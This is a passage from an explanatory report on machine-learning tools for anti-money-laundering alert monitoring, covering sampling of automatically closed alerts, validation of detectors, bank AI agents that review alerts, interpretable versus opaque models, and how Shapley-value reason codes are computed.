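For p = 1%, this is about 5%. If the true share were higher, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same bound. One per cent of 2,000 is 20, so the bank could have missed up to about 20 reportable cases, all among the 1,700 alerts that nobody opened. An exact calculation for a batch of this size gives a limit of 18.

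Whether 20 is a lot depends on how many reports the bank's alerts normally produce. At four reports per hundred alerts, roughly the ratio in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, 2,000 unsorted alerts would lead to about 80 reports, so the model has clearly picked out safer ones. But at the much lower rate in Jensen and Iosifidis's US data set, the same 2,000 alerts would contain about 11 reportable cases. A bank that closed alerts at random would then still draw a clean sample of 300 nearly one time in five, so a clean sample would be weak evidence that the model works.

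Larger samples lower the upper bound, but they use up the time the model was meant to save. To lower it from 18 cases to five, the bank would have to open nearly 800 of the 2,000 closed alerts. It could instead combine its monthly samples. If a year's samples contained no missed cases, the upper bound would be about 20 missed cases among 24,000 closures, as long as neither the model nor the customers' behaviour had changed. That condition may not hold for a year. The Dutch Banking Association advises banks to watch for declining performance and retrain periodically, for example annually, and earlier samples are weaker evidence about a retrained model.

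All of this assumes that reviewers recognise reportable cases. The association warns that they often review sampled cases more quickly, without contacting the client. If they miss half of the reportable cases as a result, the upper bound doubles to about 40. Reviewers may also look less carefully if they know that the model scored these alerts low. A bank can reduce both problems by mixing the sampled alerts, unmarked, into the ordinary queue.

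The missed cases may also be concentrated in one kind of laundering. Twenty missed cases from a single scenario that the model had in effect switched off would be more worrying than twenty spread across many scenarios. A planner at the European bank expected auditors to ask for the share of alerts closed under each scenario, which would be an easy way to notice this. The bank can then take extra samples from scenarios where the model closes nearly every alert.

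### When the model raises the alerts itself

When a primary detector flags the shop, the analyst has no rule whose condition she can verify. She learns the reason for the alert only through the bank's method of explaining scores. She can check the account for suspicious activity, but she can't tell from the account whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the score.

In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a money-mule detector used by their employer, the Singapore bank OCBC. Money mules are people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and quickly pass them on. A boosted-tree model with 280 features scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. Cases that score 0.8 or more become alerts.

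In the model's first month of live use, analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% for the five rule-based reports that OCBC had used before. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures imply about 269 confirmed mules a month, up from about 129. However, the paper also reports that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week for four weeks, which does not fully agree with its other counts.

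Even under the old rules, analysts confirmed a far larger share of alerts than the few per cent typical for laundering. Mule accounts are a narrow target, and OCBC has unusually good labels for them because some come from police orders to seize funds, so a bank looking for every kind of laundering should not expect 89%. The analysts also read a generated explanation of each alert before confirming it, so the figure depends partly on how much the explanation influenced them.

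In OCBC's test data from December 2025, the model missed about one in five known mules because they scored below the threshold of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues write that a lower threshold would find more of them but produce more alerts than the analysts could handle. American examiners would want a reason besides staffing for not lowering it. The true share of missed mules could be higher, because the test covered only cases that somebody had reviewed and so left out mules who had never attracted attention.

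On average, the customer's age, the number of accounts and the time since the latest account opening influenced scores the most. None of these features describes a transaction. Older customers tended to score higher. Age alone does not trigger an alert, but learning that age contributed most to a score gives an analyst no ground for suspicion. A bank would struggle to defend a scenario that used age as a reason for an alert, but a detector can give weight to age without anyone having proposed it. Zhang and colleagues say that such features need explicit governance and periodic review.

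The Dutch Banking Association describes a design in which the bank replaces one general model with several smaller ones, each limited to a single laundering risk such as the structuring of cash. The analyst can then see which risk triggered the alert, and the bank can set a separate threshold for each risk. But separate models have difficulty detecting suspicious combinations, and a bank with many risks to cover has many models to maintain.

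Sampling works much less well for a detector than for automatic closure. If a detector covers a million customers, a random sample of 300 that contains no missed cases still gives an upper bound of 1%, or 10,000 people. The association therefore suggests sampling just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, and extrapolating to lower scores. It acknowledges that this requires statistical assumptions. One is that missed cases become steadily rarer as scores fall. But a launderer whose method does not appear in the training data may score close to zero, and a sample taken just below the threshold won't include him. This is a good reason to keep some scenarios running, perhaps with an anomaly detector as well.

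### Switching off the scenarios

Before a bank replaces its scenarios, it has to show that the new detector is better. The traditional method is a parallel run, in which both systems monitor the same customers for a set period and staff compare the results. Suppose the scenarios lead to 100 SARs during the run and the model leads to 120, with 85 SARs common to both. Switching to the model would gain 35 reports and lose 15.

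Under a "no SAR left behind" standard, those 15 reports alone would prevent the change. The Dutch Banking Association calls this standard unrealistic because every detection system misses some cases. It would instead require a net improvement, such as more SARs in total, fewer false positives, or fewer missed cases for a similar amount of work. This seems right, because a bank that could never lose a report would have to keep every scenario indefinitely. The old system doesn't meet the standard either, because it missed 35 cases that the model found.

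A net count can hide a serious gap in detection, though. If all 15 lost reports concerned structured cash, the bank would have stopped detecting some or all of it while its total went up. The association accepts this point and wants banks to show improvement for individual laundering risks as well as overall. The count also doesn't measure the quality of reports, so a model that prompts many weak ones could look like an improvement.

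*The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025), published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, calls the parallel run "an artefact of a less advanced testing environment" and recommends testing the new model on historical data. The group does not regard a parallel run as a default requirement, provided that everyone involved agrees in advance on what evidence will be enough.

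A historical test costs less than a parallel run, but it is better at showing which earlier reports the model would have missed than which new cases are worth reporting. It can show that the model would have caught 85 of the 100 earlier reports. The 35 new cases have no recorded outcome because the old system never flagged them, so somebody has to investigate them before the bank knows whether they were worth reporting. The Wolfsberg Group expects that experts will probably need to rate a sample of these alerts. In a parallel run, analysts assess the new cases as part of their normal work, but the bank has to staff both systems.

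The test is one element of a framework in three parts that the group proposes for replacing rules.

**Transition and validation.** The bank first decides what its monitoring should achieve, given that fraud teams, front-office staff and specialist investigators now also find suspicious activity. It then tests the model against those aims. Suggested measures include coverage of priority crimes, precision (the share of alerts that are correct), recall (the share of known cases the model finds) and the quality of the resulting reports. If the model misses something the scenarios found, the bank considers how good the old report was and whether another control would have caught the activity.

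**Model risk balanced with financial crime risk.** Model risk is the harm that can come from a model's errors or misuse. The group wants banks to weigh it against the crime that goes undetected while a model awaits approval. It complains that overlapping reviews by validators, compliance staff and auditors stretch approval from weeks to months. When a bank extends an approved model to another country, the group wants reviewers to test only what has changed. It also argues that an imperfect model may be worth running if it finds crime the bank would otherwise miss.

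The bank should be able to explain which risks the model covers, how it reaches its outputs, and how analysts should use them. The explanation should include the agreed tolerance for suspicious activity that the model is likely to miss.

The argument for accepting an imperfect model is strongest when the model adds to existing controls, because its misses then leave the bank no worse off. The argument is much weaker once the bank removes its existing scenarios. The group partly recognises this, since it treats a model as more material when a bank relies on it alone for a particular risk. It also cites the US agencies' 2021 statement, which has since been replaced, in support of faster innovation.

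The group, whose members are banks that would save money under its proposals, describes some of the reports that scenarios have produced as low in quality and "questionably suspicious". That may be true, but banks seldom learn what happened to their reports, so a bank that stops filing a certain kind is relying largely on its own opinion of their value. The group says senior management must accept any resulting change in risk appetite. That acceptance means little unless the bank estimates how many cases it will miss and sets its tolerance before the switch, because afterwards it could call any number of missed cases acceptable.

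### Agents that investigate and decide

Some banks now use AI agents, software that carries out investigative steps on its own, to investigate alerts. The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* reports that the Australian financial group AMP is among the first users of one such product. The agents examine the customer's behaviour, transactions and earlier alerts, then recommend a next step with a written rationale. An analyst must approve any regulated action. Genpact, the vendor, projects that handling time will fall by up to 80%.

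The consultancy McKinsey has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. In the same report, an executive at Germany's Commerzbank says its team still makes all judgements.

Under this arrangement the analyst is responsible for the decision, as she is with ranked alerts, but she sees a recommendation and the arguments for it before she forms her own view. If a one-word priority label swayed an investigator at the European bank, a full written argument for closing the alert could well have a greater effect. If analysts approve almost every recommendation, the agent is in practice closing the alerts, even though a person's name is on each decision. A bank can check for this by recording how often analysts overrule the agent.

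The British bank Starling gives its agent more authority. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts*, the agent it deployed in 2026 investigates an alert, produces the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. When it closes an alert, the file should contain a written account, which the European bank's automatic closures lacked. But the agent writes the account of its own decision, so a persuasive explanation is not independent evidence that the closure was right. Starling has not published how far people review the agent's decisions, how many alerts it handles or how many were false before the deployment. In 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank around €34 million, partly because it had no formal method for testing and calibrating its sanctions screening. Starling could test the new agent by asking analysts to review a random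 sample of its closures before reading its reasons, and publish how many they would have escalated.

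## Choosing an interpretable model or explaining an opaque one

When an AI agent writes up its own decision, a reader cannot tell from the write-up whether the stated reasons are the real ones. A score from boosted trees raises a similar doubt, because a separate method, such as Shapley values or LIME, has to work out the reasons afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. A bank can avoid the doubt by choosing an interpretable-by-design model, whose calculation a person can follow. The usual objection is that such a model catches fewer launderers.

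### A scorecard for the corner shop

A scorecard assigns points to a few facts about a customer and adds them up. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of readable models. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) traces hand-made scorecards to a criminologist's 1928 model, which gave offenders points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. It was not a good model, but its flaws were visible to anyone who read it.

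Modern scorecards usually rest on logistic regression. The points add up to a total s, the log-odds, which the model converts into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose a bank's scorecard starts every customer at −6. It adds 2.5 if cash deposits are far above those of similar businesses, 1.5 if most deposits are round amounts, and 1.0 if the account is less than a year old. The corner shop now pays in exactly $3,000 a day, and its owner opened the account last autumn, so it gets all three:

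−6 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 = −1,

which is a probability of 0.27. The bank raises alerts at 0.20. Without the round amounts the total would be −2.5 and the probability 0.08, so there would be no alert. The round amounts demonstrably decided the matter, and anyone with the scorecard can confirm this by redoing the sum.

But the same is true of the other two facts. Without the new account the probability is 0.12, and without the high cash it is 0.03. A reason code that listed only the largest contribution, the cash, would be accurate but would omit two facts that were also necessary for the alert. None of this shows that the shopkeeper did anything wrong, since he may simply bundle his notes into thousands and leave the rest in the till.

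A scorecard's points can come from data as well as from people. According to Rudin, rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to give inaccurate scorecards. RiskSLIM, an algorithm she helped develop, instead searches for the best whole numbers between −10 and 10, and keeps the scorecard short by penalizing each feature that receives nonzero points. The search is computationally hard, but the algorithm can handle a moderate number of features within minutes.

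### Curves, rule lists and single-risk models

The shop's scorecard adds 2.5 whether its cash is three times or thirty times the normal level. An additive model replaces each fixed number with a curve:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is the starting value, x₁ might be cash relative to similar shops, and f₁ is the curve that converts x₁ into a contribution to the score. The curve might stay flat up to twice the normal level, rise steeply and then level off. A risk owner can look at the curve and ask why it rises where it does. For one customer, the analyst reads the height of each curve, and b plus these heights equals the score exactly.

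The most widely used version is the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research. It builds its curves from small trees, as boosted trees do, but each tree may use only one feature. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) describes how the software takes the features in turn and makes very small adjustments, so that their order does not affect the result. It can also add components for pairs of features, such as cash and account age, which a person can view as a coloured grid.

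A rule list consists of if-then conditions in a fixed order, and the first one that a customer meets decides the outcome. It looks like a set of scenarios, but software derives it from past cases. One algorithm for this, CORELS, minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, a rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. If one transaction in a thousand is laundering, a list that never raises an alert is wrong only 0.1% of the time. No rule could improve on that by a percentage point, so the best list under this formula would be empty. To use the formula, a bank would have to lower λ, count each missed laundering transaction as many errors, or train on a group where reportable cases are more common, such as existing alerts.

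Banks need to catch as much fraud as possible while raising few false alarms. To do this, Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *RIFF*, extract short rules from decision trees. The rules often matched or beat the original trees at low false-positive rates, and they outperformed rules that experts had tuned by hand. Most of the team works for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Decision trees are themselves fairly simple, so the comparison with them does not show that rules can match the best opaque models.

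A bank can also combine these forms. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a method in which shallow trees find useful conditions, such as "high cash and a new account", and a logistic regression then gives each condition a weight. The result is close to a scorecard, except that some lines contain two or three facts joined by "and".

The single-risk models that the Dutch Banking Association describes are readable in a different way. Each can be a rule-based scorecard or a machine-learning model, depending on how complex the risk is, and a further model combines their outputs. If one single-risk model performs badly, the bank can rebuild it without changing the others. An analyst who sees 0.8 for structuring and 0.1 for everything else knows to start with structuring. But if the structuring model consists of boosted trees, she knows only which risk scored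 high and still needs a post-hoc explanation of why. The model that combines the scores must be readable too, or she cannot tell how much the 0.8 contributed to the combined result.

### What a monotonic constraint makes readable

A monotonic constraint can make boosted trees somewhat more orderly. The bank specifies that a higher value of a certain feature must never lower the score if everything else stays the same, and the training software rejects any split that would break this rule.

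With the monotonic constraint on cash, a risk owner can be certain that no customer lowers his score by depositing more, and an analyst will not have to explain a high score caused by low cash deposits. The constraint also helps staff review a model, because they can sort its features into those that raise risk and those that reduce it. The Dutch Banking Association proposes this sorting and notes that it assumes a monotonic relationship.

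However, the constraint fixes only the direction of an effect, and its size is as hard to determine as before. Tripled cash could add 0.1 to the log-odds for an old account and 2.0 for a new one without violating the constraint. The score is still a sum over hundreds of trees, so explaining the shop's alert still requires a post-hoc method.

Experts classify monotonic boosted trees differently. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists them among interpretable models, next to explainable boosting machines. Rudin places them at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum, far from models in which a person can see how all the variables work together. Her placement is more useful for alerts, because a bank that bought a monotonic model expecting it to be readable would have trouble explaining a particular score to an examiner.

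The constraint can also be wrong. A corner shop that suddenly stops depositing cash may be as odd as one that triples its deposits, and a model that must treat less cash as safer cannot learn this from the cash total alone.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin writes mainly about bail, parole and medicine, but much of her argument applies to banks. She argues that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some cases, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

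A simple model that perfectly reproduced an opaque model's outputs could still reach them for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. A bank could make the same mistake if it imitated its detector with a simple model, found that "foreign owner" predicted high scores, and told its examiner that the detector used nationality.

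She also points out that people often know things the data do not contain. Suppose the analyst learns that the rival across the street has closed. She can see that the scorecard has no line for the closure, and that the closure explains the high cash, which added 2.5 points. Subtracting those points lowers the probability to 0.03. If she had only an opaque score of 0.97, she could not tell how much of it the closure explained.

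These arguments would matter less if opaque models were much more accurate, but Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She limits the claim mostly to structured data with meaningful features, where in her experience simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using age and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition on credit default run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, interpretable and opaque models performed equally well. An additive model won a prize there, though Rudin was on the team that built it.

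Interpretable models can also help people improve their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team correct errors in the data and false assumptions about it, which improved predictions significantly.

Rudin expects accurate simple models to exist because limited data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. It is therefore reasonable for a bank to search for one, though the search may not succeed on its data.

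Her strongest policy proposal would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. The weaker version suits banks better because it costs little and the American model guidance of April 2026 already mentions benchmarking against other models as a way to assess a design.

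Rudin's answer to the objection that people will game a model they understand applies poorly to money laundering. She argues that a well-designed score gives people a reason to improve what it measures, as when a borrower raises his credit score by becoming more creditworthy. But a launderer who stops depositing round amounts may lower his score while still laundering money. A ten-line scorecard is also easier for a corrupt employee to pass on than a model made of a thousand decision trees, so a bank that chooses one should guard it as closely as its alert thresholds.

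### Interactions, sequences and networks

The general reply to Rudin is that some problems are too complicated for readable models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* applies this reply to biology and medicine, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology produces the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. A bank could similarly argue that its duty is to find suspicious activity, and that missing some of it for the sake of a clear explanation helps only money launderers.

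One argument for using an opaque model to detect money laundering is that it can capture interactions between features. Many honest customers deposit a lot of cash, and many send money abroad, but a customer who does both deserves more attention than the two facts would suggest separately. A simple scorecard misses this because it only adds the points for each fact. The bank can add a line for the combination, or use an additive model with terms for pairs, but a person or an algorithm still has to find the right combinations. With 100 features, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Boosted trees learn such combinations from the data without anyone having to specify them.

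Rudin responds that if an opaque model finds a useful pattern, an interpretable one might be able to use it too. That is plausible for a handful of feature combinations. A bank could train boosted trees as an exploration tool, see which pairs of features matter and add those to the scorecard. It is less plausible if the opaque model's advantage comes from thousands of interactions, each too small to justify its own line on the scorecard.

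Another difficulty is that Rudin's claim is about data that already come as meaningful features, while a bank starts with a stream of payments and loses information, including their order, when it turns them into monthly totals. In *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection*, Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on the raw sequences. On part of a real, anonymised dataset, models that used only totals and similar summaries performed worse than the transformer.

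Networks are the most serious difficulty, because launderers often pass money through many accounts that look harmless individually. A graph neural network learns from an account's connections as well as its own activity, but a bank can also measure those connections first and give the results to a simple model. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of an Italian factoring firm (a company that buys other firms' unpaid invoices) in which a logistic regression used measures such as how many others a client traded with. It performed well at identifying clients connected to laundering trials, although only 288 clients had labels. They also report that a random forest did better than the original graph networks on a well-known set of bitcoin transactions. Of the 166 features, 72 described a transaction's immediate neighbours. A random forest is not interpretable either, but the result suggests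 that a table of features can capture much of the useful information in a network.

A bank rarely sees the full transaction network because it knows only about payments to or from its own customers. Zhang and colleagues chose boosted trees on customer-level features for OCBC partly for this reason. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* reports that linking accounts across providers in enough detail is currently neither technically nor legally feasible.

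### How large is the accuracy gap?

Comparing a readable model with an opaque one that uses the same features measures how much accuracy a bank gives up by choosing the readable model. People who discuss the accuracy gap often confuse this with the comparison between models that use a table of features and models that use the whole network, which does not measure that loss.

Confident statements about whether opaque models are more accurate than interpretable ones are easier to find than figures. Jensen and Iosifidis write that advanced models "often outperform" simple ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that the explainable boosting machine has accuracy comparable to that of leading opaque models, as does the 2026 work on card fraud. Card fraud is an easier test because victims complain, so the bank soon learns which payments were fraudulent.

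*GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) compares a single decision tree with a set of boosted trees at finding laundering accounts in LI-Large, a synthetic set of bank transactions from IBM. Both models use scores that rate each account for signs of smurfing (the splitting of a large sum into many small transfers), based on the shape of the network around it.

For the second comparison, *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) tested boosted trees against graph neural networks, first on basic transaction data, then with country and intermediary information added. It reports F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

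| Comparison | Measure | Simpler model | More complex model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree and boosted trees, *GARG-AML against Smurfing* | Laundering accounts among the 1,000 with the highest scores | 163 | 135 | Single tree, by 28 |
| The same two models | AUROC | 63.6% | 77.2% | Boosted trees, by 13.6 points |
| Boosted trees and the best graph network, *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, basic data | F1 | 0.15 | 0.56 | Graph network, by 0.41 |
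| The same two models, extended data | F1 | 0.19 | 0.58 | Graph network, by 0.39 |

The first two rows compare the same two models, and which one does better depends on the measure. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random laundering account above a random honest one, so it reflects the whole ranking. A bank that can investigate 1,000 accounts cares about the top of the list, where the single tree did better. The Dutch Banking Association warns that AUROC can look deceptively good when suspicious cases are rare. But the tree's lead is not robust. These figures come from the lowest of the experiment's three cut-offs, and at the middle one each model found only five laundering accounts in its top 1,000. A single tree can also grow too large for anyone to read.

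The last two rows show a much larger gap, but both models are opaque, so the comparison supports using network data without showing that a readable model would do worse than boosted trees on the same table. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Sasani, Hossein zadeh and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that modelling the network substantially improves detection, using another IBM dataset with about 5 million synthetic transactions. Simulated data probably favour network models, because the simulator generates laundering as patterns in a network and the data include the whole network.

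The choice of measure can also hide a gap between models. In *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), which classifies bitcoin addresses, boosted trees had an F1 of 0.887 for illicit addresses but 0.992 for all addresses together. Most addresses are legitimate, so nearly any competent model will score very high on the second measure.

An opaque model does not guarantee good detection either. The Rwandan study tested boosted trees on 1.43 million synthetic transactions, of which roughly 1,400 should have been laundering. At a strict threshold, the model raised 72 alerts, 64 of them correct, but found only about one in twenty laundering transactions.

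On this evidence, a bank that already uses a table of sensible features may lose little by choosing a readable model, but nobody has shown this convincingly for money laundering. There is stronger evidence that network data help, although the largest differences come from simulations. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* notes that many claimed improvements rest on private data and that comparing papers is often impossible. A bank therefore has to compare models on its own cases, preferably by counting how many extra reportable cases each finds for the same number of alerts.

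### Readable models that nobody can read

A logistic regression with 1,100 features, the number the Norwegian bank's model used, is interpretable in theory, but nobody can hold 1,100 weights in mind. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two.

Overlapping features make a regression harder to interpret. A bank might include cash deposits over one week, one month and three months, which tend to rise and fall together. The regression may then give the monthly total a large positive weight and the quarterly total a negative one. The model may still predict well, but an analyst who reads that high cash deposits over three months lowered the shop's score will reasonably think something is broken. The Dutch Banking Association strongly recommends removing features that contribute nothing, which also reduces the amount of personal data the bank processes.

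Some features are obscure even on their own. One in the Rwandan study is burstiness, which measures how irregular the gaps between an account's transactions are:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ),

where μ is the average gap and σ its standard deviation. A scorecard that gave the shop 1.5 points for burstiness would be completely faithful to the calculation and nearly useless to the analyst. The Dutch association suggests grouping technical features under plain descriptions, so that the standard deviation of cash deposits becomes part of "abnormal cash patterns over the last three months". This helps the analyst, but the label is less exact than the feature. If a group contains fifteen measurements, she is again looking at a summary of the calculation.

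Rudin concedes that making a model interpretable requires knowledge of the field and more computation, and that many organisations lack staff who can do it. She thinks the harm from a flawed model outweighs the effort. For a small bank that buys its monitoring software, the realistic option may be to ask the vendor for an interpretable version and a comparison with the opaque one.

### Which conditions favour which model

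A readable model is the better choice when the bank knows what it is looking for and a few meaningful features capture it, as with cash structuring. It also helps when the labels are doubtful. If they are biased against cash-heavy shops, the scorecard will assign too many points for cash, and a risk owner can find that line and challenge it. The same bias would be harder to find in boosted trees because it would be spread over many branches.

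An opaque model is easier to justify when it finds clearly more reportable cases than a readable model that the bank has put serious effort into building. This is most likely when the signs of suspicious activity are many and weak, or lie in sequences and networks. The choice is also easier to justify if an analyst examines every alert, because she can look for grounds for suspicion in the account itself. The bank then needs to test whether the explanations match how the model works, and it needs safeguards that don't depend on them, such as reviewing a sample of the cases the model didn't flag.

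A bank can also use both kinds of model. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a two-stage system in which a logistic regression first removes customers whose transactions are clearly harmless, and boosted trees score the rest. The system used data on about 330,000 customers in three countries, and its performance varied considerably between countries. Its designers may have wanted efficiency, but the arrangement also helps with explanation. Nobody investigates the customers removed in the first stage, so the regression's calculation is the only recorded reason for leaving them alone, and a person can check it if the regression is small enough. An analyst reviews the customers who score high in the second stage and can form her own view of them.

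## Producing reason codes for investigators

When a boosted-tree model gives a corner shop a high score, the bank has to work out afterwards which facts the analyst should check first. The usual method is feature attribution, which divides the score among the features the model used. The features with the largest shares become the reason codes on the analyst's screen.

The bank first chooses which group to compare the customer with, because a score is high only relative to a comparison group. It then calculates how much each feature contributed to the score, adds up the contributions of related features, replaces the feature names with plain phrases, and attaches the relevant transactions. Finally, it stores what the analyst saw and the model version. A mistake at any of these steps can give the analyst a misleading reason even if the score is sound.

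### Dividing one score among three features

Suppose a model uses only three facts about the shop: its cash deposits have tripled (C), they are all round amounts (R), and the account is new (N). The shop scores 0.80. To find out what each fact contributed, the bank calculates the model's average score when some of the facts are held fixed and the others vary.

| Facts known | Average score |
|---|---|
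| None | 0.05 |
| C | 0.25 |
| R | 0.10 |
| N | 0.05 |
| C and R | 0.65 |
| C and N | 0.35 |
| R and N | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The first row is the baseline, the average score of the customers the bank compares the shop with. The three facts together account for the 0.75 rise from 0.05 to 0.80.

How much of this belongs to the cash depends on what the model already knows. If the cash comes first, it adds 0.20. It adds 0.55 after the round amounts, 0.30 after the new account, and 0.65 after both. The Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players, is the average over all possible orders. Of the six orders here, two put the cash first and two put it last:

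(0.20 + 0.20 + 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.65 + 0.65) / 6 = 0.425.

For a model with M features, the formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S is a set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's average score given only the values of those features. The sum covers every such set. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

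The same calculation gives 0.250 for the round amounts and 0.075 for the new account. The three values sum to 0.75, so the analyst can add them to the baseline and get the score:

0.05 + 0.425 + 0.250 + 0.075 = 0.80.

This property is called additivity. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) call it local accuracy and give the name SHAP to the use of Shapley values for explaining model scores. They prove that only Shapley values combine additivity with two other properties: a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature has more effect.

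The proof takes the table of average scores as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't specify how to assign values to features the model isn't given, and that this choice matters. Two banks could therefore apply the formula correctly to the same model and show their analysts different reasons.

### What the list of reasons hides

The cash alone adds 0.20 and the round amounts alone add 0.05, but together they add 0.60, which is 0.35 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley method splits that 0.35 equally between them. The list then shows 0.375 for the cash and 0.225 for the round amounts, with no sign that each depends heavily on the other.

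This can mislead an analyst who learns that the rival shop has closed. With the scorecard, subtracting the points for cash gave the right score. If she subtracts 0.425 here, she gets 0.375, but the average score for a new account with round amounts is only 0.15.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, tested whether people find the equal split natural. They showed 34 online participants a simple decision tree in which a cough and a fever together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. But the participants could see from the tree that the symptoms worked together, whereas a bank's analyst sees only the result of the split.

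The same paper introduces interaction values, which report combinations separately. For the shop, they are 0.20 for the cash alone, 0.05 for the round amounts alone and nothing for the new account alone. The cash and round amounts together account for 0.35, the cash and new account for 0.10, and the round amounts and new account for 0.05. The six values also sum to 0.75 and describe the score better, but the list is twice as long. OCBC's money-mule detector has 280 features, which form 39,060 pairs. A bank could keep the ordinary list and add one line for the strongest pair, such as "high cash deposits in round amounts".

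### Unusual compared with whom?

The choice of baseline can change a reason without changing the score. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, where Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is the customer's value for that feature, and the average comes from the comparison group. Suppose each $1,000 of monthly cash deposits adds 0.05 to the log-odds, and the shop now deposits $60,000 a month. The averages below are invented.

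| Comparison group | Average monthly cash | Contribution of the shop's cash |
|---|---|---|
| All retail customers | $2,000 | +2.9 |
| The shop's own earlier months | $20,000 | +2.0 |
| Other corner shops | $30,000 | +1.5 |
| Customers with open alerts | $70,000 | −0.5 |

All four rows are correct, but they explain different things. Comparing the shop with all retail customers shows why it stands out from the bank's ordinary customers, though much of the difference is that shops take cash. Other corner shops are a more useful comparison for an analyst who already knows the type of business. The last group suits a triage model, which has to rank the shop among other alerts. An analyst who reads that $60,000 in cash lowered the score will be confused unless the screen includes the words "compared with other alerts".

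A bank can also use two baselines without noticing. Zhang and colleagues trained OCBC's mule detector on a sample with one mule for every five other customers, a far higher share than in the real population. The standard version of TreeSHAP, which they use to calculate Shapley values, takes its averages from the training sample. If OCBC used that version, its contributions compare each customer with an unusually risky group. But the language model that writes up the reasons receives each feature's median and 90th percentile across all cases. A phrase such as "higher than typical" may then refer to a different comparison group from the contribution beside it. The simplest remedy is to use one comparison group throughout and name it on the screen.

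### TreeSHAP and LIME

Three features have eight possible combinations, but 280 features have 2²⁸⁰, a number with 85 digits. No computer could go through them one by one. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed, uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through every combination.

When the algorithm reaches a test on a feature it is treating as known, it follows the shop's branch. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training customers that went each way. If 5% of those customers had tripled their cash, the high-cash branch gets a weight of 5% and the other gets 95%. TreeSHAP handles all combinations of known features in a single pass by tracking what share of the combinations of each size reaches each end point of the tree. It repeats this for every tree and adds up the results. In a test with 1,000 trees and 100 features, explaining one prediction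 took 0.08 seconds.

An older shortcut calculates each feature's contribution using only the order in which the tree tests the features. Lundberg and colleagues show the problem with another toy medical model, in which a patient with a cough and a fever scores 90, one with only a cough scores 10, and everyone else scores 0. The four groups are equally large, so the average score is 25. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 35 for the cough and 30 for the fever, which correctly ranks the cough higher. But the tree tests for the cough first, so the shortcut gives the cough 25 and the fever 40. A bank that buys its monitoring software should ask which method produces the reason codes, because the shortcut can put them in the wrong order.

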